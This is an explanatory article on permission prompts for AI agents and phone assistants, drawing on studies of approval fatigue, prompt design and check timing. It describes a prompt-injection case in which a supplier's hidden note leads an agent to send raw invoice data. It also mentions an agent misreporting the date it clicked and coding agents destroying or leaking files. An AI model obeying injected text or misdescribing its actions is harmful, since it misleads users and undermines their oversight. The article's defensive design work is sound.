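Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. They argue that users face either approval fatigue or agents that act unchecked, but they did not measure how people respond to the requests. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That doesn't prove fatigue, since careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were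 fine. To distinguish fatigue from careful approval, researchers have to include requests that people should refuse.

In the survey, 77% also said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it suggests that a phone owner might well notice an unexpected request to delete photos. It helps much less against data poisoning, such as a changed recipient, because the owner expects that prompt.

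*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, leaked or endangered files. The paper counts the user's review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Some reports fall into both groups. One prompt asked for permission to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows every command in the script. The reports can't show how often prompts prevent harm, because people rarely report harm that was avoided.

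### Android's earlier prompts

Phone owners were answering permission questions long before they had assistants that act. Early versions of Android listed everything an app wanted when the owner installed it, and the owner had to accept the whole list or give up the app. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2012 study that found few users paid attention to these screens or understood them, and cites a 2010 field experiment in which people tended to accept consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. Since 2015, Android has asked about sensitive access such as the camera or location when an app first needs it, so the owner can at least connect the question with what they are doing.

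Two lessons probably carry over to assistants. A prompt that always looks the same encourages people to approve it automatically, and a question makes more sense just before the action it concerns. Assistants also have some advantages, since "Send this to Sam" is easier to judge than a request for access to the phone's storage, and a phone assistant is unlikely to ask as often as a coding agent, which can ask dozens of times in one task. However, the owner can withdraw an Android permission later in the settings but can't reverse a payment that way.

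More recent phone research has focused on what the assistant does. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) collects 700 risky moments from more than 130 apps, such as when a request to download a song leads to a page selling a subscription. The safe response is to stop and ask the user before paying. Such a test can show whether a model asks, but not whether a person would read the question.

### Telling a bad request from a good one

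Hossain and colleagues tested the second half of the premise. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

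The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each person one of four kinds of prompt. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing, which are closer to a phone assistant's work than programming is.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
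|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55%) | 110 of 120 (92%) | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43%) | 108 of 120 (90%) | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would bring about | 29 of 120 (24%) | 103 of 120 (86%) | 33 seconds |

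With the short description, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though judging requests was their only task in the study. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Rearranging the log's facts seems to have helped a little further, but the adjusted difference of about 8 percentage points plausibly ranges from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the rearranged version.

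The better prompts also made people refuse more legitimate requests. That matters because unsafe requests would be much rarer in real use than in the experiment. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and people answer as they did with the best prompt. Out of 1,000 requests, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and refuse about 140 harmless ones. Most owners would presumably tire of this, start approving requests more readily, and catch fewer of the unsafe ones.

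People do not necessarily make better decisions about permission requests when they see fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do, must never do or had to ask about. Others were asked to approve individual actions as they came up. The rule-writers saw fewer prompts for unwanted actions but approved a larger share of them, and their agents carried out more unwanted actions. The rule-writers had approved 133 of those 148 actions when asked.

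For actions involving private data, 23 of 35 rule-writers chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Every such action in the simulated day was unwanted, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task. People may feel that choosing "ask" has already dealt with the danger, though the experiment did not test this. Gemini's "Ask every time" setting has the same weakness, because it postpones the decision until a time when the owner may be in a hurry.

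### When to ask

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied the timing of checks rather than their content. They first watched eight people use three AI agents for tasks such as booking a trip, filling a grocery cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven were unhappy with checking only at the end. Checking every step didn't appeal either, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

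When something went wrong, the participants usually went through the same four stages:

1. They looked at the result and noticed that it was not what they wanted.
2. They went back to the beginning and read through the agent's steps until they found the first mistake.
3. They told the agent how to correct it.
4. They waited while the agent redid everything from that step on.

Zhou and colleagues built their timing model on this pattern. Its inputs are the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time needed to check, search and redo. For each possible position of the next check, the model adds up the time for the check, the remaining time if all is well, and the time lost for each step where the first mistake could have happened, weighted by its probability. Software then works backwards from the last step to find the checks that take the user the least time overall. The model can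 leave out the third stage because somebody has to explain each correction no matter when the check takes place.

A dinner order might take ten steps, from opening the app and choosing the address to filling the cart. If the assistant gets each step right 95% of the time and one wrong step spoils those that follow, it gets all ten right in about 60% of orders (0.95¹⁰), so about 40% contain an error.

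The times in this example are invented. Each check takes the owner 10 seconds, inspecting one step for a mistake takes 5 seconds, and redoing a step takes the assistant 20 seconds. For simplicity, the example assumes that redone steps always go right. If the assistant makes its first mistake at step 3 and the owner checks only at the end, the owner inspects three steps and the assistant redoes eight, so the repair takes 175 seconds. If the owner also checks after step 5, the assistant redoes only three steps, and the repair takes 75 seconds. The table gives averages over all orders, including those without a mistake.

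| | One check, after step 10 | Two checks, after steps 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Looking for the mistake | 10 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Redoing steps | 48 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Total on top of the order itself | 68 seconds | 55 seconds |

The halfway check saves time here only because mistakes are common. If the assistant got each step right 99% of the time, the total would be about 23 seconds with one check and 27 with two. As assistants improve, an extra check along the way becomes harder to justify as a way of saving time.

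Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents that made planted mistakes while filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game. Tasks took 13.54% less time with checks along the way than with a single check at the end (229 seconds instead of 265), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred having checks along the way. These checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, made almost no difference when it came in the middle, and added time when it came late.

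Every pair of trials in that comparison contained a mistake, so the 13.54% measures the benefit when something has gone wrong. On an order without a mistake, the extra check only adds time. Participants' instincts were also a poor guide to where checks belong. Some wanted only a final check for shopping because it seemed trivial, although the agents often failed at it.

The finding about early mistakes is more useful for phones. A wrong delivery address set at the start can affect which restaurants appear and everything the assistant does afterwards. Gemini shows its plan for review before it takes any of these steps, then hands control back to the user at payment, after all of them. A short check once the assistant has chosen the restaurant and the address would fall between the two.

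The model has two limits that matter for consequential actions. It counts only time, so it treats a wrong message as something the assistant can redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest future research on compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. The model also assumes that a user who checks always notices a mistake. In the first study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. If the owner in the dinner example overlooked a quarter of the errors, about one order in ten would still go out wrong.

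### Asking about fewer things

One way to reduce fatigue is to let each approval cover more actions, within limits the user can see. Li and colleagues built a tool that does this. When an agent wants to email a financial report, ordinary prompts offer "Allow Once" or "Always Allow", and "Always Allow" covers every later email to anyone with any attachment. Their tool lets the user choose which files the agent may attach and who may receive them, and it asks again if the agent later tries to exceed those limits.

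In the experiment, the 16 participants chose a lasting permission in 46% of their decisions with this tool and in 13% with ordinary prompts. The tool let 42% of the agent's actions through because an earlier answer covered them. Fifteen participants preferred the tool, and one had no preference. These figures show that people will use limited permissions if a prompt offers them, but not that they would catch more bad actions. On a phone, a limited permission could let the assistant text one relative through one app without asking, rather than text anybody.

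Another way is to let the assistant act and make its actions easy to reverse. Zhong and colleagues wrote a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and asks beforehand only about sensitive access. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, the agent detected the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. This approach suits photos, notes and settings, but it can't take back a text that the other person has read or a password that has leaked. The harm was permanent in 40% of the damage reports with a known outcome.

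Salerno and colleagues warn against a third approach, in which software learns from past approvals what to allow. People may repeatedly approve requests because they are tired or short of time, and an assistant that treated those approvals as preferences would turn careless habits into permissions.

### What a useful prompt shows

Hossain and colleagues designed their best prompt around four principles:

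- It repeats the user's original instruction word for word.
- It shows the exact action, taken from a record of what the agent is about to do and not from the agent's own description.
- It states the combined result of that action and the steps before it.
- It links each claim to evidence that the user can open.

The second principle matters because agents can misdescribe their own work. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, an agent reported clicking on 4 July in a booking calendar, while the screen showed 9 July. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) describes a test in which a phone agent that requests protected data must state its intent, the data it is requesting and a reason. These are good details to require, but the model supplies them, and if a stranger's message has misled the model, it could give a misleading reason in good English.

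For a phone, four details cover most of what an owner needs:

| Detail | What the owner could catch | Where the phone could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient, with the app and whether the number is new | The wrong Sam, or an address an attacker supplied | The contact list and message history |
| Amount, with the seller and the delivery address | An extra portion, or a dinner going to another city | The shop's own checkout data |
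| Source of the request | An action that began with a stranger's email | A log of what the assistant has read |
| Whether the owner can undo it, and for how long | A permanent deletion that looks like a temporary one | The app that carries out the action |

A bare prompt might read "Send message to Sam?" A better one would read "Send 'The spare key is under the blue pot' to a number you have never texted. The number comes from an email you received today and is not in your contacts. You can withdraw the message for two minutes." The owner doesn't need to know about prompt injection to find this request odd. Most of these details would be hard to take in by ear, so a spoken confirmation would have to pick out the one unusual fact.

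The source is the hardest detail to supply. A phone can record which emails the assistant read before it proposed the action, but not which of them influenced the model. Without relying on the model's explanation of its actions, ordinary code could still check whether the recipient's number appears in the owner's contacts, in the owner's request or only in a stranger's text. The amount is easier to supply, at least when an app action provides it.

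The app also needs to supply information about whether an action can be undone, since apps differ in how long they keep deleted items. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether the user can undo an action, and that makers reserve stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

More detailed prompts take longer to answer. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took twice as long with the best prompt as with the short description. At ten prompts a day, that would be about five and a half minutes instead of under three, and owners who felt the extra time was wasted would go back to tapping yes without checking. So the full version belongs on messages to new numbers, payments and permanent deletions. A timer prompt would need only the label, and only if the words came from somebody else.
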